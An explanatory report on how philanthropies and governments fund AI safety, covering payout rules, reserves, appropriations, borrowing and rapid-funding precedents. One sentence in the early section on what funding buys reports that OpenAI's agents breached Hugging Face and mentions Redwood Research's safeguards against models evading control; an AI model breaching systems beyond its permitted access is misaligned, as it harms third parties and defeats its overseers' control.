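# Public and philanthropic money for AI safety: who should spend now and who should wait

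## The two kinds of funder and the question of timing

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their makers did not intend. Outside the AI companies, most of the money for this work comes from philanthropies and governments. A philanthropy can invest its money and spend it in ten years. A government agency usually has to spend the money its legislature grants rather than save it, but a government that decides a problem is urgent can raise far more than any foundation owns. These differences affect which of them should pay for AI safety now and which should wait.

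### What the money buys

AI safety funding mostly pays for skilled people's time and the computing power they use. Alignment researchers look for ways to train systems to do what people intend. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to learn how it reaches its answers. Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it could help someone break into a hospital's network. Grants also pay for the institutes that employ these people and the programmes that train them.

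In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker, lists some of the work it has funded. It paid for Cybench, a set of hacking tests that evaluators now run on leading models before release. It supported MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in the field. It also backs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that designs safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant and investigated the breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents.

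Durable infrastructure is the people, institutions, methods and equipment that take years to build and then stay useful for years. Examples include a trained researcher and a laboratory with the staff and machines to test any new model. A single test report doesn't count if the model's maker will replace that model in six months.

Markets pay for too little AI safety work. The usual explanation is that safety is a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they pay, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Each possible payer is therefore tempted to leave the cost to someone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) compares safety to a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. Suppose a piece of research costs $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, spread evenly over twenty companies. Each company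 gains $5 million, so none will pay for the research alone, though together they would gain ten times its cost.

The argument implies too little spending, not none. Companies have their own reasons to want models that follow instructions, and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that AI companies already invest substantially in model safety. The shortfall is largest for work whose results no company can sell, such as independent testing, published methods and open data on AI progress. Not every funder free-rides, either. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that some states may be what the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group", actors with so much at stake that they will provide a public good whatever others do. Whether any state is in that position matters a good deal here, because philanthropies and governments can also each leave the other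 to pay.

### Private money: pledged, held and spent

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. Its main funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. In 2025, it directed roughly $1 billion to all its causes combined, including global health, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

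Estimates of AI safety funding depend heavily on what is counted. The news site Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, counted only technical alignment and oversight projects and found about $12 million for 2024 (Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). That is a fourteenth of the figure for the wider category. Comparisons with other causes also go out of date quickly. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about twenty times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies an AI safety total of about $450 million to $750 million, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit in 2026.

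Forbes India's *Change agents* puts the money behind the grants at about $10 billion in Good Ventures, another $11 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune and an unstated sum in donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose donor takes the tax deduction when contributing and can recommend grants years later. The couple also moved an early stake in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, into a separate nonprofit. Forbes valued that stake at $500 million in November 2025. By September 2026 it could have been worth over $7 billion, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, though that figure uses an upper bound for the size of the holding.

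The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is much richer but has so far given much less to AI safety. It held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets (Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the *New York Times* on a new tax filing). Its grants that year came to about $41 million, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. In principle, this fortune is an endowment, which is money invested so that it or its returns can be spent in later years. An endowment of $1 billion that earns 5% can pay out $50 million a year without shrinking. But nearly all of the foundation's fortune consists of claims on a single company that has not yet listed its shares.

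The foundation's giving has since sped up. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion with no time frame, and in March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion within a year (WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026)). By early December it had approved $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million (TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*). Much of that goes to causes other than AI safety, such as disease research. Zaremba describes the AI Resilience programme as having more than $130 million of grants nearing completion. The safety of AI models is one of the programme's four areas, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

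The other kind of funder is people who own shares in AI companies and have promised to give them away. Anthropic's stock began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and a few existing holders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026)). Very little of that cash is available to charity, because existing shareholders sold only 23.65 million of the shares, worth just under $2 billion, and the rest of the proceeds went to the company.

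Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price (KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). In March 2026 the same pledge was worth $37.8 billion (Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). Its value rose because investors put a higher price on the company, and it would shrink if that price fell.

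Other Anthropic shares may reach charities. The company has set aside 5% of its stock for an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, worth about $80 billion in late November. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch estimates that employees may have pledged about $23 billion more and that the company's promise to match their gifts could add $53 billion. No one knows how much of this will go to AI safety. The fund's first commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, and before the listing the company had said little about which causes would follow, beyond ruling out lobbying and political giving (Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, KSL reports, and some of what they give will go into donor-advised funds first. In September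 Stan wrote that the next wave of AI safety money depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic has since listed, and OpenAI may follow as early as 2027.

### Public money

Governments pay for AI safety through specialist bodies and research programmes. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British science and technology ministry, tests leading models and funds research. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models and works on technical standards. Both depend on appropriations, which are a legislature's permission to spend a set sum on a set purpose, usually within a set time. For example, a legislature might give an agency $10 million to test AI models before the end of the fiscal year. If the agency spends only $8 million, it generally cannot save the other $2 million for later.

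Two British research programmes give some idea of the scale of public funding. ARIA, a state agency for high-risk research, has a £59 million ($79 million) project called Safeguarded AI, and the AI Security Institute leads the £15 million ($20 million) Alignment Project with a mix of public and private backers, Transformer reported in 2025. These totals cover whole programmes and exclude the running costs of both bodies, so they are a minimum for public spending and only roughly comparable with private money. Still, Coefficient Giving committed more than three times their combined value in August 2026 alone. But the British state spends over £1 trillion a year, and ten times the combined value of these programmes would be less than 0.1% of that.

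### Now or later

A reserve is money that a funder intends for AI safety and deliberately holds for later use. Shares that an Anthropic employee is not yet free to sell don't count, because the employee hasn't chosen to hold them. Even the Good Ventures billions are hard to classify, since Tuna and Moskovitz say they want to give away the vast majority of their fortune as fast as they can, yet it keeps growing (Forbes India).

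One reason to hold a reserve is the chance of a warning event, an incident or discovery that makes governments take AI risk more seriously. An AI agent knocking out part of a power grid would probably qualify. Another reason is a possible intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and progress becomes much faster. A few months of safety work during that period might matter more than the previous ten years of it. In either case, funders might want a surge, a rapid increase in spending to several times its earlier level. For example, an institute with $50 million one year might get $300 million the next.

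Whether a surge in funding achieves anything depends on the field's absorptive capacity, the amount of money it can use well in a given period. If only 200 people can run a certain kind of evaluation, tripling the budget will mostly raise their pay. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" (KSL). Public money is hard to deploy too.

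Funders also differ in how patient they are. A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a funder counts later benefits for less than present ones, so a patient funder has a low rate. At 1% a year, a benefit ten years away counts for about 90% of the same benefit today, and at 10% it counts for less than 40%. A foundation may be more patient than a government because it has no elections to win, but a donor who expects an intelligence explosion within three years has strong reason to hurry.

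With two kinds of funder and two times to spend, there are four possible divisions.

- Public now, private later. Governments build the institutes and train the staff, while philanthropies keep a reserve for needs that nobody can yet foresee or that governments are too slow to meet.
- Private now, public later. Philanthropies build up the field while it is small and politically obscure. Governments come in with a surge once a warning event has made the case for them.
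- Both now. This suits someone who thinks that time is short, or that the field can absorb all the money on offer.
- Both later. Research may be cheaper when AI systems can do more of it, and funders will know more about which dangers are real. The risk is that the later money arrives and finds no one to hire.

These cases are extremes. Any real funder would spend something in both periods, and the dispute is over when to spend most of the money.

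Who should pay for AI safety depends partly on when each funder can act. The theory of public goods suggests that governments should pay, because a government, unlike a foundation, can tax free riders. But suppose the government will not act for another five years, and a good evaluator takes five years to train. If everyone else holds back because safety is the government's job, training will start in year five and the first evaluators will be ready in year ten.

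Deciding when to spend also requires knowing who holds the money. Suppose someone proves that half of all AI safety money would do more good in 2031. If a foundation holds that half, it can put the money in an account and let it grow. A government has no such account, so the ministry would spend the money on something else, and AI safety funding in 2031 would depend on the votes of future legislators.

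The funders also react to each other. Crowding out happens when one funder's spending causes another to spend less on the same thing, as when a foundation closes its testing programme because a state institute has opened one. Crowding in is the opposite. A ministry might take on a laboratory, for example, because a foundation has shown that it works. Both kinds of funder also hire from the same small pool of people, so whether a foundation should spend its next $300 million this year depends partly on how many of those people a government is about to hire. The government's timing likewise depends partly on the foundation's hiring.

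## Which funder can save money for later

The case for spending public money now and saving private money for later assumes that foundations can save and governments cannot. This is roughly true of American philanthropy, although some of the largest AI fortunes would be awkward to hold in reserve. It is less true of governments, which have set up long-lived funds for medicine and universities and can usually borrow if they have no savings.

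### How long a philanthropy can hold money

A private foundation is a charity usually funded by one person, family or company. Since 1969, American law has required these foundations to spend a minimum amount on charitable purposes each year. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Private Foundations*, the minimum is generally 5% of the market value of the assets the foundation does not use directly in its charitable work, less any debt it took on to buy them. A foundation with $1 billion of investments must pay out about $50 million a year.

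The deadline for paying out the minimum is fairly loose. Under the U.S. Code's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* (2015), a foundation has until the end of 2027 to pay out its minimum for 2026. If it misses that date, it owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, and a further 100% if it does not make up the shortfall within 90 days of an IRS notice (IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*). It can also set money aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects. If it pays out more than its minimum, it can count the excess towards its minimum in the next five years.

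The rule slows saving but does not prevent it, because investments often earn more than 5%. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), an advocacy report in favor of faster foundation giving, found a median payout of 5.1% in 2024 among the 144 private foundations with more than $1 billion. It cites average returns of 7.2% a year over five years for a much larger group. At those rates, a $1 billion foundation would have about $1.23 billion after ten years. Inflation of 2% a year would cancel nearly all of that gain, leaving the foundation with about the same buying power.

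Still, the rule is a burden for a foundation that wants to save everything for a warning event. Paying out 5% of its assets every year for ten years leaves it with about 60% of what it would otherwise have had. The other 40% isn't wasted if it goes to AI safety, but the foundation has had to spend it early. Trammell (2021) calculates in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* that a very patient funder with a small share of a cause's money can find such a rule almost as bad as losing its whole budget.

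Donor-advised funds have no minimum payout, so a donor can keep money for AI safety in one until 2040. These funds held $326.5 billion in more than three million accounts, according to Uchida (2026). As a group they pay out 25.3% a year, against 8.1% for private foundations, according to Chariot, a company that handles gifts from these funds. But that figure combines accounts that empty every year with accounts that pay out nothing. Collins and colleagues found that four of the largest sponsors, the charities that legally own the accounts, had an average of $6.84 in assets for every $1 of grants in 2025. A foundation can also meet its 5% minimum payout by giving money to a donor-advised fund, where it can stay unspent. The Biden administration proposed restricting this in 2022, as Crowe's *Changes proposed for private foundation grants to donor-advised funds* explains.

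The most serious attempt to set a deadline was the Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, or ACE Act, which Senators Angus King and Chuck Grassley introduced in 2021. Council on Foundations' *Summary of Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act ("ACE Act")* describes the two options it would have given donors. Donors who wanted their tax deduction immediately would have lost their say over the money after about 15 years, and the fund's sponsor would then have owed a 50% tax on anything it failed to distribute in time. Donors could instead have had 50 years, but with no deduction until the money reached a working charity. The bill would also have exempted foundations from the tax on their investment income in any year they paid out at least 7%.

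Even this bill would have done little to stop someone saving for AI safety. A donor who gave cash in 2026 could have kept control of it until 2040, and most people who worry about an intelligence explosion expect to need the money well before then. The bill's rules on unlisted shares would have mattered more, because donors would have received no deduction until the sponsor sold the shares. That would have made giving early less attractive to staff at private AI companies.

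The bill had stalled by December 2022, according to InvestmentNews' *DAF payout bill stalls in Congress* (2022). PG Calc, a firm that serves charity fundraisers, judged in a mid-2026 blog post, *The State of Play* (2026), that any major charity bill was highly unlikely to pass in the current Congress. Senator Todd Young's *Young, Bennet Introduce Legislation to Support More Charitable Giving Opportunities* (2026) describes a bill that would make donor-advised funds easier to use by widening older Americans' options for giving from retirement accounts. These donors cannot now transfer money from those accounts tax-free into donor-advised funds.

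Supporters of a deadline argue that the public has already paid for part of these gifts. Collins and colleagues estimate that tax relief covers up to 73 cents of each dollar that the richest donors give, so taxpayers could reasonably expect some benefit soon. A patient donor can reply that the public also includes taxpayers in 2035, but that reply is convincing only if the donor has a good reason to wait, and the law doesn't require one. Donors also can't count on the present rules lasting. Private foundations held nearly $2 trillion by June 2026, and *Foundation assets keep growing amid tax threats* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the administration was considering new taxes on them.

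The two largest pools of AI company money fall outside the 5% rule. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that the rule does not apply to it. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains why it still qualifies as a public charity in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. If the rule did apply, the foundation would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year. Its 2025 grants were tiny by comparison, but it began that year with only about $14 million on hand (Slashdot).

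Anthropic set up its Public Benefit Fund as a limited liability company, which has no duty to give anything away. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, said that Anthropic could take the money back (Marketplace, *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?*, 2026). The fund could therefore hold money for as long as Anthropic likes, but AI safety groups can't rely on that money being there.

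### What can go wrong with a private reserve

The U.S. Code (2023) taxes any grant from a donor-advised fund to an individual, or to anyone for a purpose that is not charitable. The sponsor owes 20% of the grant, and a manager who knowingly agreed to it owes 5% (Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule*). Scholarships count as grants to individuals, according to Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds*. A fund can pay a university that employs an interpretability researcher, but it can't pay that researcher to work alone for six months. It also can't support an election campaign, and the charities it supports may do only limited lobbying.

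These limits matter for a reserve because its owner does not yet know how the money will be used. Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident in 2029 and Congress starts writing a safety law. A donor might then think lobbying is the best use of the money, but have most of it in an account that cannot fund a lobbying campaign. Cash in the donor's own bank account could be spent on anything, though without the tax deduction.

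A reserve of AI company shares can also be slow to turn into cash. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. An employee who decided to fund an emergency project after a warning event might have no cash for two months.

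These restrictions will ease. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists the dates on which shares become free to sell, including up to 3 billion shares by mid-May 2027. The share price will remain a risk. A warning event that made safety work more urgent could also frighten investors or lead to rules that cut AI companies' profits. If a donor held $10 billion of shares and the price fell by 60%, the reserve would shrink to $4 billion just as it was needed. Selling some shares early and buying other investments reduces this risk, but the donor would miss any further rise in the shares sold.

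Donors and their successors also change their minds. Giving money to a foundation or a donor-advised fund is irrevocable, but a general promise to spend it on AI safety usually isn't, so the donor can later choose malaria nets instead. In 1976, Henry Ford II resigned from the board of the Ford Foundation, which his family's fortune had built, complaining that it had lost touch with the business system that paid for it. A founder can reduce this risk by writing the purpose into the governing documents or setting a date by which the money must be spent. Both steps reduce the flexibility that is much of the reason for holding a reserve.

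Promises of future money are even less reliable. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed the FTX Future Fund, one of the larger funders of AI safety in 2022. When his company collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some donors never get round to giving, and money can sit in a foundation for twenty years without anyone having decided that waiting was best. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe" (KSL).

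### How public money lapses

Most American agencies get their money from appropriations that last one fiscal year. In the earlier example of an agency with $10 million to test AI models, suppose the money is for fiscal 2027, which runs from October 2026 to September 2027.

1. During the year, the agency obligates the money, which means that it makes binding commitments such as contracts and grants. By 30 September 2027 it has obligated $8 million.
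2. On 1 October the appropriation expires. The agency can't use the other $2 million for anything new.
3. For the next five years, the agency can still pay bills on the commitments it made in time.
4. At the end of September 2032, the Treasury closes the account and cancels whatever is left.

The agency has to commit the money by the deadline, but it doesn't have to pay it out by then. In some programmes it can use this year's money for a grant that supports a laboratory for three or four years. That protects the laboratory from cuts in next year's budget, but it doesn't let the agency save money for an unforeseen emergency, because the agency must choose the recipient and the purpose now.

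A president can also use the deadline to stop spending that Congress has approved. In August 2025, the Trump administration asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid and froze the money while the request was pending. The fiscal year had only about a month left, so much of the money was due to expire whether or not Congress agreed.

The British system is similar. Parliament votes money for a year that ends on 31 March, and departments return unspent cash to the government's central account. The Treasury lets a department move a small part of its budget into the following year, but only if the department reports the expected underspend in advance. If the science ministry sees in the autumn that the AI Security Institute will spend £5 million less than planned, it may be able to keep that sum for the next year, but not if it finds out in April, after the year has ended. An older scheme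 let departments carry forward unspent budgets and build up balances over many years. The Treasury abolished it after the 2010 spending review and cancelled the balances, with the largest losses falling on the departments that had saved the most.

An agency that can't keep unspent money has a reason to spend it before the year ends, even on something of little value. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, looked for this in American federal contracts. They found that spending in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. That rush could be sensible, since a manager might hold some money back for surprises and then buy useful things in September. But they also found that large information technology projects started at the end of the year had substantially lower quality ratings than those started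 earlier.

The Department of Justice had special permission to keep unspent money for later technology projects, and its year-end projects did not show the same drop in quality. This evidence covers only one department and one kind of purchase, and AI safety research might differ. But it suggests that agencies waste less when they can save even a little, and that Congress can let them do so without setting up an endowment.

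### Governments that do save

Congress often gives agencies more than a year to spend their money. Military research money usually lasts two years and shipbuilding money five. Some appropriations are "available until expended", which means they have no end date. Congress has commonly funded the main research account of the National Institute of Standards and Technology this way, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of that institute. So the center, one of the main American public bodies for AI safety, may not face the September deadline. It would still struggle to build a large reserve, because Congress can respond to a large unspent balance by canceling it or appropriating less the next year.

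Project BioShield was a deliberate reserve. In 2003, Congress set aside about $5.6 billion to buy vaccines and treatments against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks over the following ten years. Drug companies had little reason to develop an anthrax vaccine that no one might ever need, and the reserve showed them that the government would have money to buy one. At first, the government could pay almost nothing until a company delivered. The first big contract, $877 million for an anthrax vaccine from a small company called VaxGen, went badly, and the government cancelled it in 2006. Later contracts did put vaccines and antitoxins into the national stockpile. But Congress also moved well over $1 billion from the reserve to other health programmes, mostly for related work such as early drug development. When the ten years ended, Congress went back to voting money annually, starting with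 $255 million for 2014.

Australia's Medical Research Future Fund is closer to a private endowment. The government set it up in 2015 and paid money in until it reached its A$20 billion target in 2020. The board that runs the country's sovereign wealth fund invests the money, and the government spends some of the proceeds on medical research. The annual spending limit originally depended on the returns the board expected, but Parliament later fixed it at A$650 million. The capital has survived several changes of government. However, the fund pays out a steady income, so it suits a permanent research programme better than a surge in spending.

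Japan's university endowment is larger, at ¥10 trillion, and most of it is a government loan to the Japan Science and Technology Agency. The agency began investing the money in 2022 and is meant to give a few leading universities up to ¥300 billion a year from the profits. The universities have to meet growth targets in return. The fund lost money in its first year and made a large gain in its second. Tohoku University was the first to qualify for support. If the investments earn less than the loans cost, the universities get less and the agency still owes the money.

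California used borrowing to protect a field of research from national politics. In 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells. Three years later, California's voters approved $3 billion of state bonds to pay for such research through a new agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine. Lawsuits held up the bonds until 2007. In the meantime, philanthropists bought $45 million of short-term notes from the state, knowing they might lose the money if the state lost in court, and the governor arranged a $150 million state loan. The bonds gave the agency more than a decade of funding that legislators did not have to renew each year. By 2019 it had nearly run out of money for new grants and had to return to the voters, who narrowly approved another $5.5 billion in 2020.

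The International Finance Facility for Immunisation, or IFFIm, lets governments spend future public money on vaccines now. Governments sign legally binding promises to pay IFFIm over many years, sometimes twenty or more. IFFIm sells bonds backed by those promises and gives the cash to Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. IFFIm then uses the governments' payments to repay investors. Suppose a country promises $50 million a year for twenty years, or $1 billion in total. At an interest rate of 4%, investors would provide about $680 million today. The first donors, led by the United Kingdom, promised about $4 billion, and IFFIm sold its first $1 billion of bonds in 2006. Governments have since added to their pledges, and IFFIm raised money for vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic.

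A group of governments could use the same method to build AI testing laboratories now and pay for them through the 2040s. The method suits durable infrastructure because it stays useful while the payments continue. But later governments would have to keep paying even if the laboratories turned out badly.

### Borrowing instead of saving

A government that already has debts gains little from saving. Suppose it has $1 billion to spare, and its debt and investments both carry 4% interest. If it puts the money in an AI safety fund, it will have about $1.48 billion after ten years. If it pays off debt instead, it will owe about $1.48 billion less after ten years than it otherwise would, and can then borrow that amount to spend on AI safety. Either way, its spending and net debt end up the same. A foundation can't borrow on nearly the same scale because it has no future tax revenue to reassure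 lenders.

The American response to Covid-19 shows how quickly a government can borrow in an emergency. Congress had no pandemic fund close to the size it needed, but it passed a $2.2 trillion relief law in March 2020, sixteen days after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic, and the Treasury borrowed the money. AI safety would need far less. Even $10 billion is less than 0.2% of what the federal government spends in a year, and borrowing it would hardly affect lenders.

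Some governments can't borrow so easily. Many American states must balance their operating budgets, and poorer countries may be unable to borrow in a crisis. Even Britain had trouble in September 2022, when a plan for large unfunded tax cuts sharply raised its borrowing costs. An AI disaster that damaged the banking system could also make borrowing harder. But for a rich country that wants a few billion dollars for safety research, the obstacle is almost always getting the decision made.

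A public reserve is therefore mainly useful when that decision might come too late or not at all. The American government keeps a Disaster Relief Fund so that help can start after a hurricane without waiting for a new law. An AI emergency fund could do the same. It would also give some protection against a future government that cared less about AI safety, but the legislature that created a fund can usually empty it, as Congress partly did with BioShield.

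Governments can save money for later, although an ordinary agency on an annual budget can't save much. A legislature can create a fund that lasts for decades, and a rich state can do without one if it is willing to borrow. A foundation needs only its board's agreement to hold its money until 2032 and can spend it the day the board decides to. A government needs a political majority to set up a reserve and leave it alone, or to borrow when the time comes. Private savings are therefore most valuable for work that a government would refuse to fund or would approve too late. They are much less valuable in an emergency so obvious that legislators would borrow the money within weeks.

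## Which funder can scale up quickly, and what must exist first

A frightened legislature could vote $10 billion for AI safety within weeks, but researchers might wait months to receive any of it, and some laboratories would need years to hire the right people. How well a funder can scale up quickly depends on how much money it can raise, how soon that money reaches researchers, and how freely it can choose the work. Governments can usually raise the most and private funders tend to be quicker and freer, but neither can quickly increase the number of experienced researchers.

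### How much money each can raise

Operation Warp Speed was the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The government announced it on 15 May 2020 and had committed about $13 billion by the end of the year, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO. Americans began receiving vaccines on 14 December, seven months after the announcement. GAO says a vaccine usually takes about ten years or longer to develop.

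Warp Speed's money saved time by letting companies run some stages of vaccine development in parallel, as *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* explains. A company normally runs a small trial, checks the results, runs a larger trial and only then expands production. Each stage costs more than the last, so working in this order keeps the company from spending heavily on a vaccine that fails. The government also paid to expand production of some vaccines still in trials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021). Pfizer and BioNTech took no federal money for development, but they had a large advance order. Some of the vaccines the government backed failed, including one from Merck that didn't work well enough.

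More money couldn't remove every delay in producing COVID-19 vaccines. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, under a third of the 200 million they had contracted to deliver by the end of March. GAO found a shortage of suitable factories, and one plant waited four to twelve weeks for supplies that had usually shipped within a week. Skilled workers were also scarce, so officials asked for 16 Defense Department staff to do quality control at two plants until the plants could hire their own.

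The programme also began with a technology that was nearly ready. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines use tiny fatty particles to carry mRNA, a molecule with instructions for making a protein. Researchers had spent decades working on both parts, according to *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era*, and the first trials of Covid-19 vaccines had begun before Warp Speed existed. A surge in AI safety funding would have fewer nearly finished methods to support. It could pay for more testing and better computer security, but no one yet has a proven way to keep a much more capable AI system under control.

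The American government can also move money towards AI without a warning event. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission to speed up scientific research with AI. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the mission had no defined budget at the time. Eight months later, more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to it, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

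On the day the $5 billion was announced, the Energy Department selected 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026), but they share only about $250 million to $300 million, based on figures in AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). The Defense Department expected to add more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, but Congress had not yet passed that year's spending bills. Not all of the $5 billion was extra money for science. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that it would come from existing agency budgets, while total federal research funding was set to fall.

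None of the 18 research challenges that the White House announced for the Genesis Mission is about making AI systems safe. They include childhood cancer, the electricity grid, weapons parts and quantum computing. The closest is a plan to detect biological threats early, which could help if someone used AI to design a pathogen. Some of the 278 projects may also make scientific AI tools more reliable. But a government can spend billions on AI without making safety a goal, so public enthusiasm for AI won't necessarily bring money for AI safety.

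Private fortunes have begun to rival these sums. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged $112 billion, more than eight times what Warp Speed committed in 2020, but the pledge is in shares and covers all causes. Donors can also spend a fortune only once, while Congress could fund a $13 billion programme every year.

### How quickly the money reaches researchers

In March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, came up with an emergency research fund during a five-minute phone call, according to Fortune (2023). They launched it as Fast Grants about ten days later. It offered scientists $10,000 to $500,000 and aimed to decide within 48 hours of an application, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*. The founders expected a few hundred applications at most and got 4,000 in a week. Over the year, they raised more than $50 million and made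 more than 260 grants, according to RealKM's *COVID-19 pandemic demonstrates both strength and weakness of science funding models* (2021).

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of medical research, was much slower. Its Covid-19 grants that year took an average of 151 days from the call for proposals to the award, according to *NIH funding of COVID-19 research in 2020* (2021). That figure includes the time scientists spent applying, so it exaggerates the gap with Fast Grants. The NIH also gave out $2.2 billion, about 44 times as much as Fast Grants raised. By January 2022, Fast Grants had stopped taking applications because it was short of money.

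Fast Grants could make decisions quickly partly because it accepted applications only from lead researchers already working on Covid-19. They had laboratories and staff, so reviewers didn't have to judge whether they could build a team. Even then, scientists sometimes couldn't use the money when it arrived. RealKM notes that university ethics boards stayed slow to approve trials during the pandemic, so a grant made in two days might pay for a trial that couldn't start for months.

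The founders later surveyed the scientists they had funded. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. These answers may be too generous, since the founders were asking their own grantees, and they don't measure how useful the work was. One clear success was SalivaDirect, a Covid-19 spit test from Yale. Its inventors' experience also shows that private money can be slow, since they couldn't get timely funding from Yale's own School of Public Health, although the university had an endowment of more than $30 billion.

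Some public funders were fast. After the SARS outbreak, Canada's public health research agency received 18 proposals within two weeks and approved four within ten days of submission, according to *Rapid, responsive, relevant (R3) research*. British public funders issued their first calls for Covid-19 research in February 2020 (Chinnery, Pearce and colleagues, 2021, *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding*), before Fast Grants existed. The NIH usually takes nine to eleven months to fund a proposal, and much of that delay comes from review procedures that a government could shorten in advance.

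Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder in AI safety, also has money waiting because it has too few grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written in about May 2026, a senior staff member says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If the organisation hires one person fewer, millions of dollars usually "just sit in an account for another year". It had also closed one of its open calls for proposals to give staff more time to find founders for new organisations.

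Some readers doubted the shortage was real. One, who had made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. That fund hires people for a month or two to review applications, so Coefficient Giving could presumably do the same. The post's author replied that some good organisations were waiting for a review, some wanted to depend less on a single funder, and some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. That standard is partly a choice, because a funder that accepted more mistakes could spend faster. A colleague thought AI safety funders had already begun to investigate grants less thoroughly than a year earlier.

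Funders have more reason to accept mistakes during a surge. If a warning event gave researchers only six months to influence a new law or a new model, a careful funding decision in month five would be almost useless. A funder can prepare by choosing trustworthy recipients and agreeing on how much each could use, then send the money when the need arises.

### Who chooses the work

Fast Grants required the work to have a chance of helping with the pandemic within six months, but otherwise let recipients spend the money as they liked. When the founders surveyed scientists, 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints.

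Public money usually comes with more instructions than philanthropic money. Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale, learned in January 2026 that the government would not renew one of his grants because its programme was ending. His laboratory was already using AI to design genomes, so he wrote a proposal that fitted the Genesis Mission and won funding, as Riddle reports in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*. A scientist whose research had nothing to do with AI couldn't have done the same.

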